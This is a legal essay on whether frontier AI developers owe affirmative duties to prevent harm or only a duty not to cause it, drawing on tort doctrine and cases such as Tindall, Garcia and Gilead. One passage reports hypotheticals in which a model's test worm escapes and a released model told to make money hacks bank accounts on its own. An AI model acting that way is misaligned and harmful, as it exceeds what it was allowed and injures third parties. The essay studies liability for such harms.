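# Should frontier AI developers have a duty to prevent harm, or only a duty not to cause it?

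## The question, and how negligence law treats acts and omissions

Negligence law lets people sue those whose carelessness has injured them. In the United States and, broadly, in other English-speaking countries, it requires a driver who sees a pedestrian step into the street to take care to brake, but it does not require a bystander who sees the same pedestrian to do anything, even shout a warning. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, by the law professors Abraham and Kendrick (2019), opens with these two cases to illustrate the traditional distinction: people must take care not to injure others, but as a rule they need not protect others from dangers they did not create.

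Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), do not fit neatly on either side of the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. They resemble drivers in that they build the thing that may do the damage. But they also run services into which people type their plans and troubles, and their models reveal dangers in other companies' products. In those cases a developer can look more like a bystander who is unusually well placed to see the danger. Which of a developer's obligations already follow from the ordinary duty not to injure, and should the law add duties to protect people from dangers that come from elsewhere?

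A duty to refrain requires not injuring others through one's own conduct, while an affirmative duty requires protecting someone from a danger one did not create. Older cases call a breach of the first misfeasance and a bystander's failure to act nonfeasance. The names are slightly misleading, because a duty to refrain can require action. A driver may have to brake to avoid hitting someone, and an AI company might have to test a model, build safeguards into it, or hold it back. Few people dispute this much. The harder disagreement is over dangers that arise at least partly outside the company's own conduct.

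### Tort law and the elements of negligence

Negligence is one kind of tort. A tort is an act or omission that harms people or their property and for which a court will grant a remedy, usually money. Most tort law in the United States is state law, and judges made most of it case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). Tort law compensates injured people, deters harmful conduct, and occasionally punishes it.

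Judges framed tort law in general terms, so it applies to a new technology without a new statute. Ramakrishnan (2026) starts from this point in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calling the current regulation of frontier AI models before harm occurs "anemic" and concluding that, until this changes, the common law of torts will largely govern their development.

To win a negligence claim, the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove four things. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal crash by looking at a phone. The first element is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the plaintiff, which motorists owe to pedestrians and other drivers. The second is breach, meaning that the defendant failed to take that care, as the motorist did by looking at the phone instead of the road. The third is damage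 of a kind the law recognises, such as death, bodily injury or damage to property. Courts are much less willing to hear claims for lost revenue alone. The fourth is that the breach caused the damage. This requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the two are closely enough connected, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated an injury of that sort.

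A claim fails if any one element is missing, and for AI the last may be as hard to establish as the first. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal the bank login of someone who may never learn that AI was involved, or whose system it was. It also notes that courts apply foreseeability flexibly, sometimes calling an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

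A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, while the jury normally decides the other elements of negligence, including whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the injury. CALI's *Negligence*, a textbook chapter for law students, attributes this partly to experience, since judges see the same patterns of accident throughout their careers and most jurors serve only a few times, if ever. Judges can use the duty question to end a case very early. *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, which Justice Kruger (2021) wrote for the California Supreme Court, concerned athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. The case had not got past the complaint, so the court assumed that the athletes' allegations were true and asked only how a judge should decide whether the sport's governing bodies owed them protection. A developer that wins at this stage never has to persuade a jury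 that it behaved sensibly, and it will often avoid handing over its internal records. That is a large part of why the line between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters so much to the parties.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Someone who keeps wild animals or stores explosives in a populated area must pay for the resulting injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution. The seller of a defective product is often in a similar position, though van der Merwe and colleagues describe products liability as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state, and when they wrote in 2024 the more common view was that software by itself is not a "product". Regulation, unlike most tort law, applies before anyone is hurt. A legislature or agency sets requirements, officials check compliance, and a company can be penalised for breaking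 a rule even if no injury follows. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance usually counts in a company's favour without settling the matter.

A liability regime is the set of rules that determines whom a victim can sue, for which injuries, under what standard of care, and with what defences or limits on payment. Judges developed one such regime, ordinary negligence. Legislatures can write others for particular industries, as Congress did for civilian nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined special liability rules with compulsory insurance.

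### The two default rules

The clearest statement of the line comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Under the general rule in Section 7, a person "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care" whenever their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". In exceptional cases, however, a court can deny or limit liability for a whole class of cases if it can state a principle or policy that justifies doing so, according to the text in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, an article for defence lawyers.

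Under section 37, a person whose conduct "has not created a risk of physical or emotional harm to another" owes that person no duty of care unless a court finds that one of the affirmative duties in sections 38 to 44 applies.

The distinction between acts and omissions depends on what counts as "conduct". The Restatement's official comments look at "the actor's entire conduct", so a driver who fails to brake has created a risk by driving, even though the fault lies in an omission. Likewise, a seller who fails to warn a buyer of a product's hidden danger falls under section 7, because selling the product created the risk. How much to include in "entire" conduct is less obvious than the comments suggest, and Abraham and Kendrick doubt that the distinction holds up under this approach.

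Restatements don't bind courts, and Steenson (2023) finds that state courts have received the Third Restatement's treatment of duty very unevenly. Some have adopted its view that foreseeability has no place in deciding whether a duty exists, others still use foreseeability to decide that, and a few have rejected the Restatement's approach. The broad contrast between the two sections is much more settled than the details. California, for instance, states both rules in its own words. Kruger starts from an 1872 statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by want of ordinary care, then limits the general duty to defendants who created a risk or made the plaintiff's position worse, so someone who comes across a drowning or a mugging generally has no legal duty to help.

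In that opinion, Kruger writes that a defendant can be far more involved in the plaintiff's activities than a chance spectator and still "play no meaningful part in exposing the plaintiff to harm". The general duty comes from creating or increasing the risk, not from being close to events. This distinction bears directly on companies that know a great deal about their users.

The broad rule in section 7 is also the newer of the two. According to CALI, early common law rarely recognised a duty of care unless the parties had a contract or some other recognised relationship. By 1883 English judges were moving towards a general duty, and American courts generalised it in the twentieth century, largely through cases about dangerous products. The majority rule became that everyone must avoid conduct that foreseeably injures others. Section 37 keeps the older starting point for people who did nothing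 to create the danger.

A Pennsylvania case is the standard illustration of how harsh this can be. In September 1957, a coal strip-miner named John Bigan asked Joseph Yania, another mine operator who had come to talk business, to help him start a pump. The pump stood in a trench that held eight to ten feet of water, between walls sixteen to eighteen feet high. Yania jumped from the top of the wall into the water and drowned. His widow sued on the grounds that Bigan had taunted and enticed Yania into jumping, failed to warn him of the danger, and done nothing to rescue him.

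In *Yania v. Bigan*, Justice Jones (1959) took all three allegations as true and still ruled for Bigan on each. He held that taunting might be negligent if the target were a young child or a mentally impaired person, but not if he was an adult in full possession of his faculties. The danger of the trench was as plain to Yania as to Bigan, so Bigan had nothing to warn him about. Jones accepted that Bigan had a moral duty to rescue the drowning man, but held that he had a legal duty to do so only if he bore some legal responsibility for the danger.

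If either of the first two claims had succeeded, Bigan would have been responsible for the peril. That would have met the condition, and the rescue claim would have looked very different. Lawyers for an injured person therefore first try hard to show that the defendant helped create the danger, and argue for a duty to rescue only if that fails. The reservation about children may also matter for companies whose chatbots talk to them.

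Courts have kept the no-duty rule while admitting that its results can be morally questionable. Kruger gives the usual reasons: people should be free to decide whether to help a stranger without fear of a lawsuit, it is difficult to set a legal standard for unselfishness, and courts have no workable rule for cases where fifty people all fail to rescue the same victim. The last reason is weaker when only one party can see the danger, as is sometimes true of an AI developer. Many countries in continental Europe and Latin America do require easy rescues, meaning those that do not endanger the rescuer. After a man collapsed in a bank lobby in Essen, Germany, in 2016 and later died, several customers who had stepped over him had to pay fines of several thousand euros.

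Even the common law makes exceptions to the rule. A person may owe an affirmative duty because they have a special relationship with the victim or with the person who poses the danger, or because they promised or tried to protect someone. They may also owe one because their earlier conduct, even if careful, left a continuing risk, because they have begun a rescue or interfered with help from others, or because a statute requires it.

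### What a frontier developer does that can injure people

A frontier model passes through several stages, and people can be hurt at each of them. The developer first trains a baseline model on an enormous amount of data, including much of the text on the internet. It then improves the model's abilities through further training on specialised data and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks. Along the way it tests what the model can do. Staff may use the model inside the company, sometimes before outsiders have access or without any release. To release the model, the developer can keep it on its own servers and let customers send requests, publish the weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model), or widen access in steps.

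A developer that keeps a model on its own servers runs a continuing service. It processes what users write, can update the safeguards, and can close accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others run. This control matters legally. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's hands.

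The same three writers offer three hypothetical cases, which show that harm could begin as early as testing. In one, researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a developer releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive worm. The writers think it plausible that existing tort law would make the developer liable in all three cases. This is a prediction, since no court had decided such cases, and they acknowledge that there was little if any case law on general-purpose models.

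Case law has since begun to appear. Ramakrishnan describes a first major batch of tort suits over foundation models (general-purpose models like those at issue here), including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California that August. Legislatures have mostly responded to the kinds of harm these plaintiffs allege, such as suicides induced by chatbots. Policy researchers also worry about much larger harms. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts how law and policy might reduce the risk of catastrophe from dangers such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control.

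### Five test cases

This report divides the problem into five situations, ranging from the clearest case of causing harm to the clearest case of failing to rescue. The three in between have elements of both.

The faulty-advice case is the closest to the driver's because the model's output injures the user without a criminal's involvement. A user asks a developer's chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, the model wrongly answers that they are, and the user takes them and ends up in hospital.

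In the flagged-user case, a developer's staff read a user's conversations and see that the user seems to be planning violence. The company tells no one else, and the user later attacks someone. The company did not commit the violence, but it had evidence of the plan that the victim and the police did not.

In the stolen-model case, thieves break into a developer's systems, copy a model's weights, and use the model to do harm, for example by writing a worm that shuts down hospitals. The developer is a victim of the theft, but it also made the model and chose how well to guard it.

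In the late-discovery case, a developer tests a model with reasonable care, releases it, and learns months later that it has a dangerous ability or flaw the tests missed. People now face a risk that the developer created without fault, and the developer may be the only one that knows about it.

In the bystander case, a developer uses its model to examine software that another company wrote and sells, and finds a flaw that criminals could exploit. If the developer keeps quiet and attackers later find the flaw themselves, its silence resembles that of the person on the street corner. Developers already know of many such flaws. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

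## Where causing harm ends and failing to prevent it begins

Courts treat a driver who fails to brake as someone who caused harm, although her fault is an omission. The reason matters to AI developers because most complaints about them also describe omissions, such as not testing a model enough, leaving out a safeguard, or seeing an alarming conversation and telling nobody. If courts treated every defendant who failed to do something as a bystander, developers would owe the public very little.

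### Omissions that are really acts

*The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980) compares a driver who fails to brake and hits a pedestrian with a person who sees someone drowning and refuses to throw a rope within reach. Both fail to act, and both failures are but-for causes of the injury, since the pedestrian would be unhurt if the driver had braked and the swimmer would be alive if the other person had thrown the rope. The ordinary test of causation therefore does not distinguish the two cases.

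Weinrib solves this by applying the but-for test to the risk instead of the injury. The pedestrian would have been in no danger without the driver, whereas the swimmer would be drowning even without the person holding the rope. Weinrib calls the driver's failure "pseudo-nonfeasance", a term he borrows from a 1949 article. The failure looks like a pure omission only if one ignores the earlier driving that created the risk.

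In *Newton v. Ellis*, an English case of 1855, the defendant had dug a hole in a highway and left it unlit, and the plaintiff had an accident there at night with his carriage. The defendant argued that the case was only about his failure to light the hole, which would have made him no more responsible than a passer-by who noticed it and did nothing. The judges treated the digging and the failure to light the hole as one act.

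Whoever creates the risk need not be at fault for creating it. In a Manitoba case from 1963, a driver knocked over a traffic sign through no fault of his own and left its metal post embedded in the road. He did not report it, and the next day the post impaled and killed another motorist. Most of the judges rejected the claim because they thought the death too extraordinary to foresee. Weinrib sides with the dissenting judge, who distinguished the man who had created the hazard from a motorist who merely drove past it.

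The same reasoning covers people who make an existing danger worse. Weinrib writes that leaving a stranger to drown may be nonfeasance, but hiding the rope that others might throw is misfeasance.

A company that releases a model has created a risk, like someone who digs a hole, so it owes the ordinary duty of care even when the plaintiff complains of something the company failed to do.

Weinrib notes in a footnote that his test, taken literally, would make a car-factory worker guilty of misfeasance if he failed to help someone injured by one of the cars, since his labour helped to create the risk. Courts must therefore ask whether the defendant's contribution was substantial and close enough to the injury. In 1980 Weinrib thought this limit had no practical importance, because courts were finding misfeasance too rarely. It matters much more for a general-purpose model that millions of people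 use, since such a model will have some remote connection to a great many injuries.

### Abraham and Kendrick's attack

Abraham and Kendrick think the test gives the wrong answer even for the driver. Suppose the road is so busy that if she had stayed at home, another car would have been in exactly the same place. The pedestrian would have faced the same risk without her, yet nobody thinks this excuses her. Under the Restatement's official comments, however, a court deciding whether a shop created a risk of criminal attack by opening late at night in a dangerous neighbourhood would have to consider whether its customers would have faced an equal risk elsewhere. Abraham and Kendrick see no reason why the background level of risk should matter for the shop and not for the driver.

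Whether a defendant caused harm or failed to prevent it also depends on what its conduct is compared with. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, a 1928 New York case, a company had contracted to supply a city's fire hydrants but did not provide enough water when a warehouse caught fire. The warehouse's owner sued and lost. Some scholars defend the result on the ground that the warehouse would have burned anyway if the water company had never existed. That is true if the city would otherwise have had no water supply, but it would presumably have hired another company, which might have kept the hydrants working. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions, because the alternative could be a world without chatbots or one in which the user turns to a rival chatbot.

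Other ways of drawing the line are no better, in their view. Saying that only the driver caused the injury does not settle the matter, because whether we call someone a cause can depend on whether we already think he had a duty. If a guide lets a blind companion walk into traffic, we readily call the guide a cause, although physically he did no more than a stranger on the same kerb. Saying that the driver creates a risk while the bystander merely withholds a benefit just restates the conclusion.

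Their best evidence is how courts have treated landlords. A landlord fits a poor lock on the front door of an apartment building, and an intruder gets in and attacks a tenant. Under the older common law the landlord owed the tenant no duty, partly because judges did not see him as having done anything. From the 1970s courts recognised a duty but described it as an affirmative one, an exception to the usual rule. Some courts now treat it as ordinary negligence. The landlord's behaviour is the same in all three periods. Courts still disagree about when shops have a duty to protect customers from attack. Some require warning of an imminent attack, others require evidence of earlier incidents, and others weigh all the circumstances.

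Abraham and Kendrick see some merit in the idea of a characteristic risk. Hitting people is a characteristic risk of driving, and someone who chooses to drive accepts the obligations that go with it. Coming across a stranger in danger, however, is not a characteristic risk of walking. They warn that this distinction rests on a shared cultural understanding of each activity. People have had a century to form one about cars but only a few years to form one about chatbots, and it is far from settled whether a user confiding a plan for violence is a characteristic risk of offering a chatbot that people confide in.

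Abraham and Kendrick trace the confusion to the word "misfeasance", which implies a wrong. Courts declined to require strangers to rescue people because they wanted to protect the freedom of those minding their own business. But a person can give up some of that freedom without doing anything wrong, for instance by driving a car or opening a shopping centre. Abraham and Kendrick call this middle category "feasance". Judges had no name for it, so they assumed that any defendant who had not behaved badly at the outset must be a kind of bystander, and then had to invent exceptions.

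Abraham and Kendrick would replace the old categories with a first question about whether the defendant was involved enough to be potentially responsible for the plaintiff's safety. A shopping centre's existence is enough to meet that condition, even if no one can identify a particular act that put the customer in danger. The case then becomes an ordinary one about reasonable care. If the parties had a relationship, a court would look for an implied promise, or for conduct the plaintiff was entitled to rely on. Courts could still limit liability by finding that the defendant had been careful enough, that the injury was too remote, or that some stated policy justified a limit. Abraham and Kendrick do not expect courts to abandon the traditional labels, and would accept judges treating them as descriptions that are relevant to whether a duty exists but do not decide it.

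On this approach, a company that runs a chatbot would rarely count as a bystander to what happens in the chatbot's conversations, because the company built it.

### Sebok's reply

The law professor Anthony Sebok, who reviewed a draft of the article for the online legal journal Jotwell in January 2019, agrees that the line between acting and not acting is vague. Tort law has many vague terms, such as "reasonable", but juries usually apply them. Here a judge decides which side of the line a case falls on, and a great deal depends on the decision.

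Sebok's philosophical objection is that Abraham and Kendrick erase the line between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If all conduct creates some risk, and choosing to do nothing is conduct, then everyone who could have helped has created a risk. Sebok links this view to act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, and doubts that it is common in ordinary language or morality. This seems to me an unfair reading of the article as printed.

 

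In the final version, Abraham and Kendrick write that "virtually all conduct creates some risk of harm". They accept that the driver imposes a physical risk on the pedestrian while the bystander does not, but they object that this difference is thin and gives little help in cases involving landlords and shops.

Sebok's practical objection is stronger. If courts drop the special category, claims that now fail because the defendant created no risk will fall under the general duty of care in section 7. Judges who still want to stop them will use the clause that lets a court deny a duty in a whole class of cases for policy reasons. That only moves the difficult problem from one chapter of the Restatement to another. Abraham and Kendrick could answer that the change is still worthwhile because judges would have to name the policy instead of calling the defendant a bystander. In practice, more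 claims against AI companies would survive the first motion to dismiss.

### The English test of making matters worse

Under the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), people must take care not to make matters worse, but in general they have no duty to make things better. To tell the two apart, a court asks whether the injured person would have been better off if the defendant had never undertaken the whole activity. In their judgment, Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows give the example of a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake. Forgetting is an omission, but the car would not have rolled down the hill if he had never driven there, so he made matters worse.

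Early on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on an English main road and ended up in a ditch. He had once worked as a road gritter and understood the danger, so he waved to warn passing drivers before phoning the police. Officers arrived, put out a "police slow" sign and swept up the debris. After an ambulance took Kendall away, they removed the sign and left. About twenty minutes later, another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both men.

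Tindall's widow argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if they had never come. For the purposes of the appeal, the police accepted that he would have. The judges agreed that this kind of claim can succeed. Someone who knows, or ought to know, that a person needs help and that he has discouraged or prevented someone else from giving it must take reasonable steps to help. This "interference principle" is the same idea as Weinrib's hidden rope.

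The widow still lost her case. Nothing suggested that the officers knew, or should have known, that Kendall had been warning other drivers. As far as they could tell, he was an injured man who needed an ambulance. The judges called the failure to protect other motorists a serious dereliction of public duty, but it gave her no claim in negligence because the officers had not made the ice any more dangerous.

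In England, clumsy help creates no liability if it leaves people no worse off than no help would have. Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows rely on earlier cases about fire brigades. One brigade had to pay because its officers turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire then spread out of control. Another, which could not find enough working hydrants, was not liable. By the same reasoning, a developer would not acquire a duty merely because its safety staff read an alarming conversation and handled it badly. It might acquire one if a worried friend reported the user, the developer replied that it was dealing with the matter, and the friend therefore did not call the police.

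The English rule answers part of Abraham and Kendrick's objection, since courts applying it imagine the defendant doing nothing, rather than doing the job better. But the rule doesn't specify which activity to leave out. For the police, it was obviously their visit to the accident. An AI company trains a model, runs a chatbot and employs people to read flagged conversations. If a court imagines only that nobody read the conversations, the company has made nothing worse, but if the court imagines there was no chatbot, the company may have made things worse.

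### A chatbot and a withheld drug

The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* took a broad view of what counts as causing harm. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. Under Florida law, a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty of care to the people within it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test, treating the release of the app to the public as the relevant conduct. On that view, a missing age check is much like a driver's failure to brake, because both are part of an activity that creates the risk. Conway also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, so far as they concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

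The ruling has limits as a precedent. Conway was a trial judge deciding whether the claims could go ahead, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning on duty. It was also comparatively easy to find that the company had created the risk, because the person who died was the user and the complaint concerned his own conversations with the product.

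Plaintiffs have a harder task when they sue over something a company held back. The drugmaker Gilead sold an HIV medicine, TDF, that could harm the kidneys and bones. It had also invented a related drug, TAF, with fewer of these side effects. About 23,000 people sued in California, alleging that Gilead had unreasonably delayed bringing TAF to market. According to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026), an account by Gilead's lawyers, the plaintiffs conceded that the company had adequately disclosed the side effects. They did not argue that TDF was defective or that Gilead should have withdrawn it.

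Gilead's delay in selling the allegedly safer drug looks like an act if we describe it as part of a careless way of selling pills that injured people, and like an omission if we describe it as declining to launch a new product. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024), the California Court of Appeal let most of the litigation continue, reasoning that a manufacturer's duty of care goes beyond not selling a defective product. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one in August 2026. It held in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) that a manufacturer owes no duty of care to users of a nondefective drug when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer alternative.

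At the Lectern's blog post *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that liability would create "substantial burdens" and could harm innovation, public health and patient safety. These policy reasons would apply whether one called the delay an act or an omission. They support Sebok's prediction that judges who want to limit liability will find a way to do it whatever happens to the older categories.

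An AI developer could cite the decision if users of an older model complained that it should have released a more careful successor sooner. The decision would be much less useful to a developer that had a working safeguard and left it switched off. The court's reasoning depends heavily on TAF not yet having completed large-scale human trials or won regulatory approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers*. A company can often test a software filter quickly and install it without a regulator's approval. An injured chatbot user would also have no reason to concede that the product was sound. The user would argue that it was defective because a safer design was available, a common way to prove a design defect, and would cite the unused filter as evidence.

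### Placing the five cases

In each of the five test cases, the developer will want a narrow description of what it did and the injured person will want a wide one, and neither description is neutral. The developer has helped to create almost every risk that involves its models if its conduct is described as "building artificial intelligence", but none if it is described as "not sending an email". A sensible middle course, in the spirit of Weinrib and the English judges, is for the description to include whatever the developer did that made this particular injury more likely.

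The faulty-advice case is then clearly one of causing harm. The developer may say that it only failed to add a check for dangerous combinations of medicines, but its model generated advice that the two were safe together. That advice establishes a duty of care, though the user must still prove carelessness and causation. The case is harder if the user mentions both medicines while asking for a recipe, and the model supplies the recipe without a warning. The danger existed before the conversation, and the model did nothing to increase it. Unless the user had reason to rely on the chatbot for a warning, this looks much more like a failure to rescue.

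The late-discovery case resembles the Manitoba road sign because the developer created the risk without fault. A court that considered only what the developer did from the day of the discovery would be treating it as a passing motorist, which Weinrib, Abraham and Kendrick would all reject. How much the developer must do remains an open question, especially for copies of a model that it no longer controls.

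In the stolen-model case, the developer resembles the landlord with the poor lock, but its position is weaker because it also made the dangerous model that was stolen. Abraham and Kendrick point out that courts treat claims against careless gun owners as ordinary negligence when someone else fired the shot. The claim against the developer may still fail on causation, either because the thieves committed a crime or because evidence shows they could have done the same damage with a model that anyone can download.

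Of the five cases, the bystander case is closest to a true failure to rescue, because another company wrote the flawed software and the flaw was there before anyone looked. But what the developer does next can change that. If it keeps both the model and the discovery to itself, it has not added to the danger. If it releases a model that can find the same flaw for anyone who asks, it has made an attack more likely, and its silence begins to look like a failure to warn of a danger it has increased. If it persuades an outside researcher who found the flaw not to report it, it has stopped someone else from helping.

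The flagged-user case is the hardest to classify because it depends on the transcript. A plaintiff will describe a company that kept a dangerous person in conversation for months, while the company will describe employees who read some messages about a crime they had no part in. If the model encouraged the user or helped him choose a target or a weapon, the plaintiff's description is more accurate and the ordinary duty of care applies. If he only confided in the model and it gave him no help or encouragement, the developer knew about the danger without adding to it. The victim's family would then need an exception to the no-duty rule, and would most likely start by arguing that the company had a special relationship with its user.

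## Special relationships that create a duty to protect

Kruger writes that a special relationship with the victim gives the victim "a right to expect" protection, as bus passengers may expect the driver to call for help when a fight breaks out. A relationship with the dangerous person creates a duty only if it brings the ability to control that person, as a jailer can control a prisoner. In the flagged-user case, the victim's family would have to rely on the developer's relationship with the user, because the victim may never have used the chatbot. If the user himself is harmed, his family would rely on the developer's relationship with him as the victim.

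### The recognised relationships

Section 40 of the Third Restatement lists relationships with the person at risk that create a duty to protect. Carriers owe this duty to their passengers, innkeepers to their guests, schools to their students, landlords to their tenants and custodians to the people in their custody. Businesses that open their premises to the public owe it to the people who come in, and employers owe it to employees who are in imminent danger, or injured and helpless. Section 41 lists relationships with the person who poses the danger. Parents must take reasonable care to stop their dependent children from hurting others. Employers have a similar duty concerning their employees, custodians concerning the people in their custody, and mental health professionals concerning their patients.

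Courts and drafters have added to these lists over time. Schwartz and Appel, two defence lawyers, note in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) that schools and landlords were not on the 1965 Restatement's list. The drafters of the new Restatement told courts they could recognise further relationships, and suggested family members as a likely candidate. So the absence of AI companies from the lists does little to settle whether they have a duty to protect.

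There is no neat definition of a special relationship. Abraham and Kendrick observe that the victim usually depends on the defendant in some way, but not always. They treat a 1976 Michigan decision that recognised a duty between two drinking companions as an outlier.

### California's two steps

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the California Supreme Court set out how judges should handle a relationship that no court has ruled on before. The athletes had sued USA Taekwondo and the US Olympic Committee, which oversaw it. USA Taekwondo had registered their coach and suspended him after learning of the allegations, but then let him coach at its competitions for several more months before banning him. The Court of Appeal let the claim against USA Taekwondo proceed, reasoning that an organisation able to register, discipline and bar a coach could control him. It dismissed the claim against the Olympic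 Committee, which could regulate USA Taekwondo but could not control the coach. The Supreme Court reviewed only the method and took no position on whether the Court of Appeal had applied it correctly.

The judge first asks whether a special relationship, or something else such as an undertaking or a statute, gives rise to a duty to protect. If nothing does, the claim fails. If something does, the judge turns to seven considerations from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case about landowners and their visitors:

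- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury
- how much moral blame attaches to that conduct
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm
- how heavy a burden the duty would place on the defendant, and what it would do to the community
- whether insurance is available, what it costs and how common it is.

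The athletes argued that the Rowland factors could create a duty by themselves, even for a defendant with no special relationship to anyone involved. Kruger, writing for a unanimous court, rejected this and held that the factors can only limit a duty that already exists. Courts look for a special relationship in how the particular parties dealt with each other, and then use the factors to decide whether policy justifies an exception for a whole category of cases.

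In an earlier case, a man caught in a gang-related shooting at his mobile-home park sued the landlord. Landlords have a special relationship with their tenants, but the court declined to require them to turn away applicants they believed were gang members. It reasoned that landlords would end up discriminating by race, family or appearance, and that the screening would probably not prevent such shootings. An AI company could make the same argument against a duty to refuse accounts to people who seem dangerous. The argument would be weaker against a duty to act on a specific threat that an existing user had typed.

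A plaintiff suing an AI company cannot get past the first step by showing that the company foresaw the attack and could easily have prevented it, because those points belong to the second step. If the family in the flagged-user case did get past the first step, they would no longer have to prove from the transcript that the model encouraged the attack. Justice Cuéllar, who concurred with Kruger, described special relationships as a way for courts to avoid the often subtle question of whether the defendant helped create the danger.

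### A university and its students

Damon Thompson transferred to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2008 and soon began to hear other students insulting him. Staff urged him to see the university's counsellors, campus police took him for a psychiatric evaluation, and a team that advised on worrying students discussed him at its weekly meetings. In June 2009 he pushed another resident of his dormitory, and the university expelled him from its housing. On 6 October a teaching assistant reported another outburst in a chemistry laboratory. Two days later, Thompson stabbed Katherine Rosen, who worked next to him in the laboratory, in the chest and neck. Administrators had decided that same day to find out whether he was having similar trouble in other classes. Rosen survived and sued the university.

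*The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a California Supreme Court decision, is the closest thing to a precedent for extending special relationships to a new kind of institution. The judges identified four features in the established examples. One party depends on the other for protection. The other has superior control over the means of protection, like a bus driver whose passengers cannot choose who boards and need the driver to let them out. The duty covers a limited group of people. The relationship often benefits the party who owes the duty, since shops and hotels could not survive without customers.

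The judges thought universities fitted this pattern. Students are adults, but many are away from home for the first time and rely on the university for a safe place to learn. The university makes the rules, employs counsellors and police, and can discipline people. It owes the duty only to enrolled students, and only during activities tied to the curriculum, over which it has some control. The duty mostly doesn't cover what students do off campus or at parties. Justice Chin agreed that the duty applies in the classroom but would have left other activities for a later case.

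For decades California's lower courts had ruled the other way, usually in cases about drunken students, reasoning that universities no longer acted as substitute parents. The Supreme Court disapproved several of those decisions. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether UCLA had been careless, without holding the university liable, and warned judges and juries against relying on hindsight.

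The California Supreme Court has held that police officers have no special relationship with the citizens they serve, even when they know of a risk to a particular person. Knowing of a danger is therefore not enough to create the relationship. An AI company's staff may have read every message and still owe no duty on this ground unless the other features are present.

### Dating sites, forums and ride-hailing

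Online services have won most of the reported disputes over whether a special relationship gives them a duty to protect. American plaintiffs must first overcome section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 does not cover content that the company helped to create, so a chatbot company would find it hard to use as a defense for its model's own replies.

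The first case to get past that barrier was *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), which concerned Model Mayhem, a networking site for the modelling industry. An aspiring model alleged that two rapists had used the site to lure her to a fake audition, where they drugged and raped her, and that the site's owner, Internet Brands, already knew about the men and had warned nobody. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that section 230 did not bar her claim. But Internet Brands had not yet had a chance to dispute that it had a special relationship with her, and the court expressly left that question open.

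In a later case, Mary Beckman sued Match.com, which had paired her with a man who viciously attacked her. *Unfortunate Expansion of ‘Failure to Warn’ Exception to Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the Ninth Circuit at first let her try again, understanding Nevada law to require a warning when a defendant actually knows of a specific harm to a known, foreseeable victim. But in *Mary Beckman v. Match.com, LLC* (2018), the same court ruled that Match had no duty to warn her without a special relationship. Under the test the court took from Nevada cases, she had not shown that "submission to the control of the other" limited her ability to protect herself. The ruling does not bind later courts. Goldman, a law professor who defends section 230, concluded in *Failure-to-Warn Claim Against Match.com Fails* (2018) that such claims end the same way as before but take more time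 and money.

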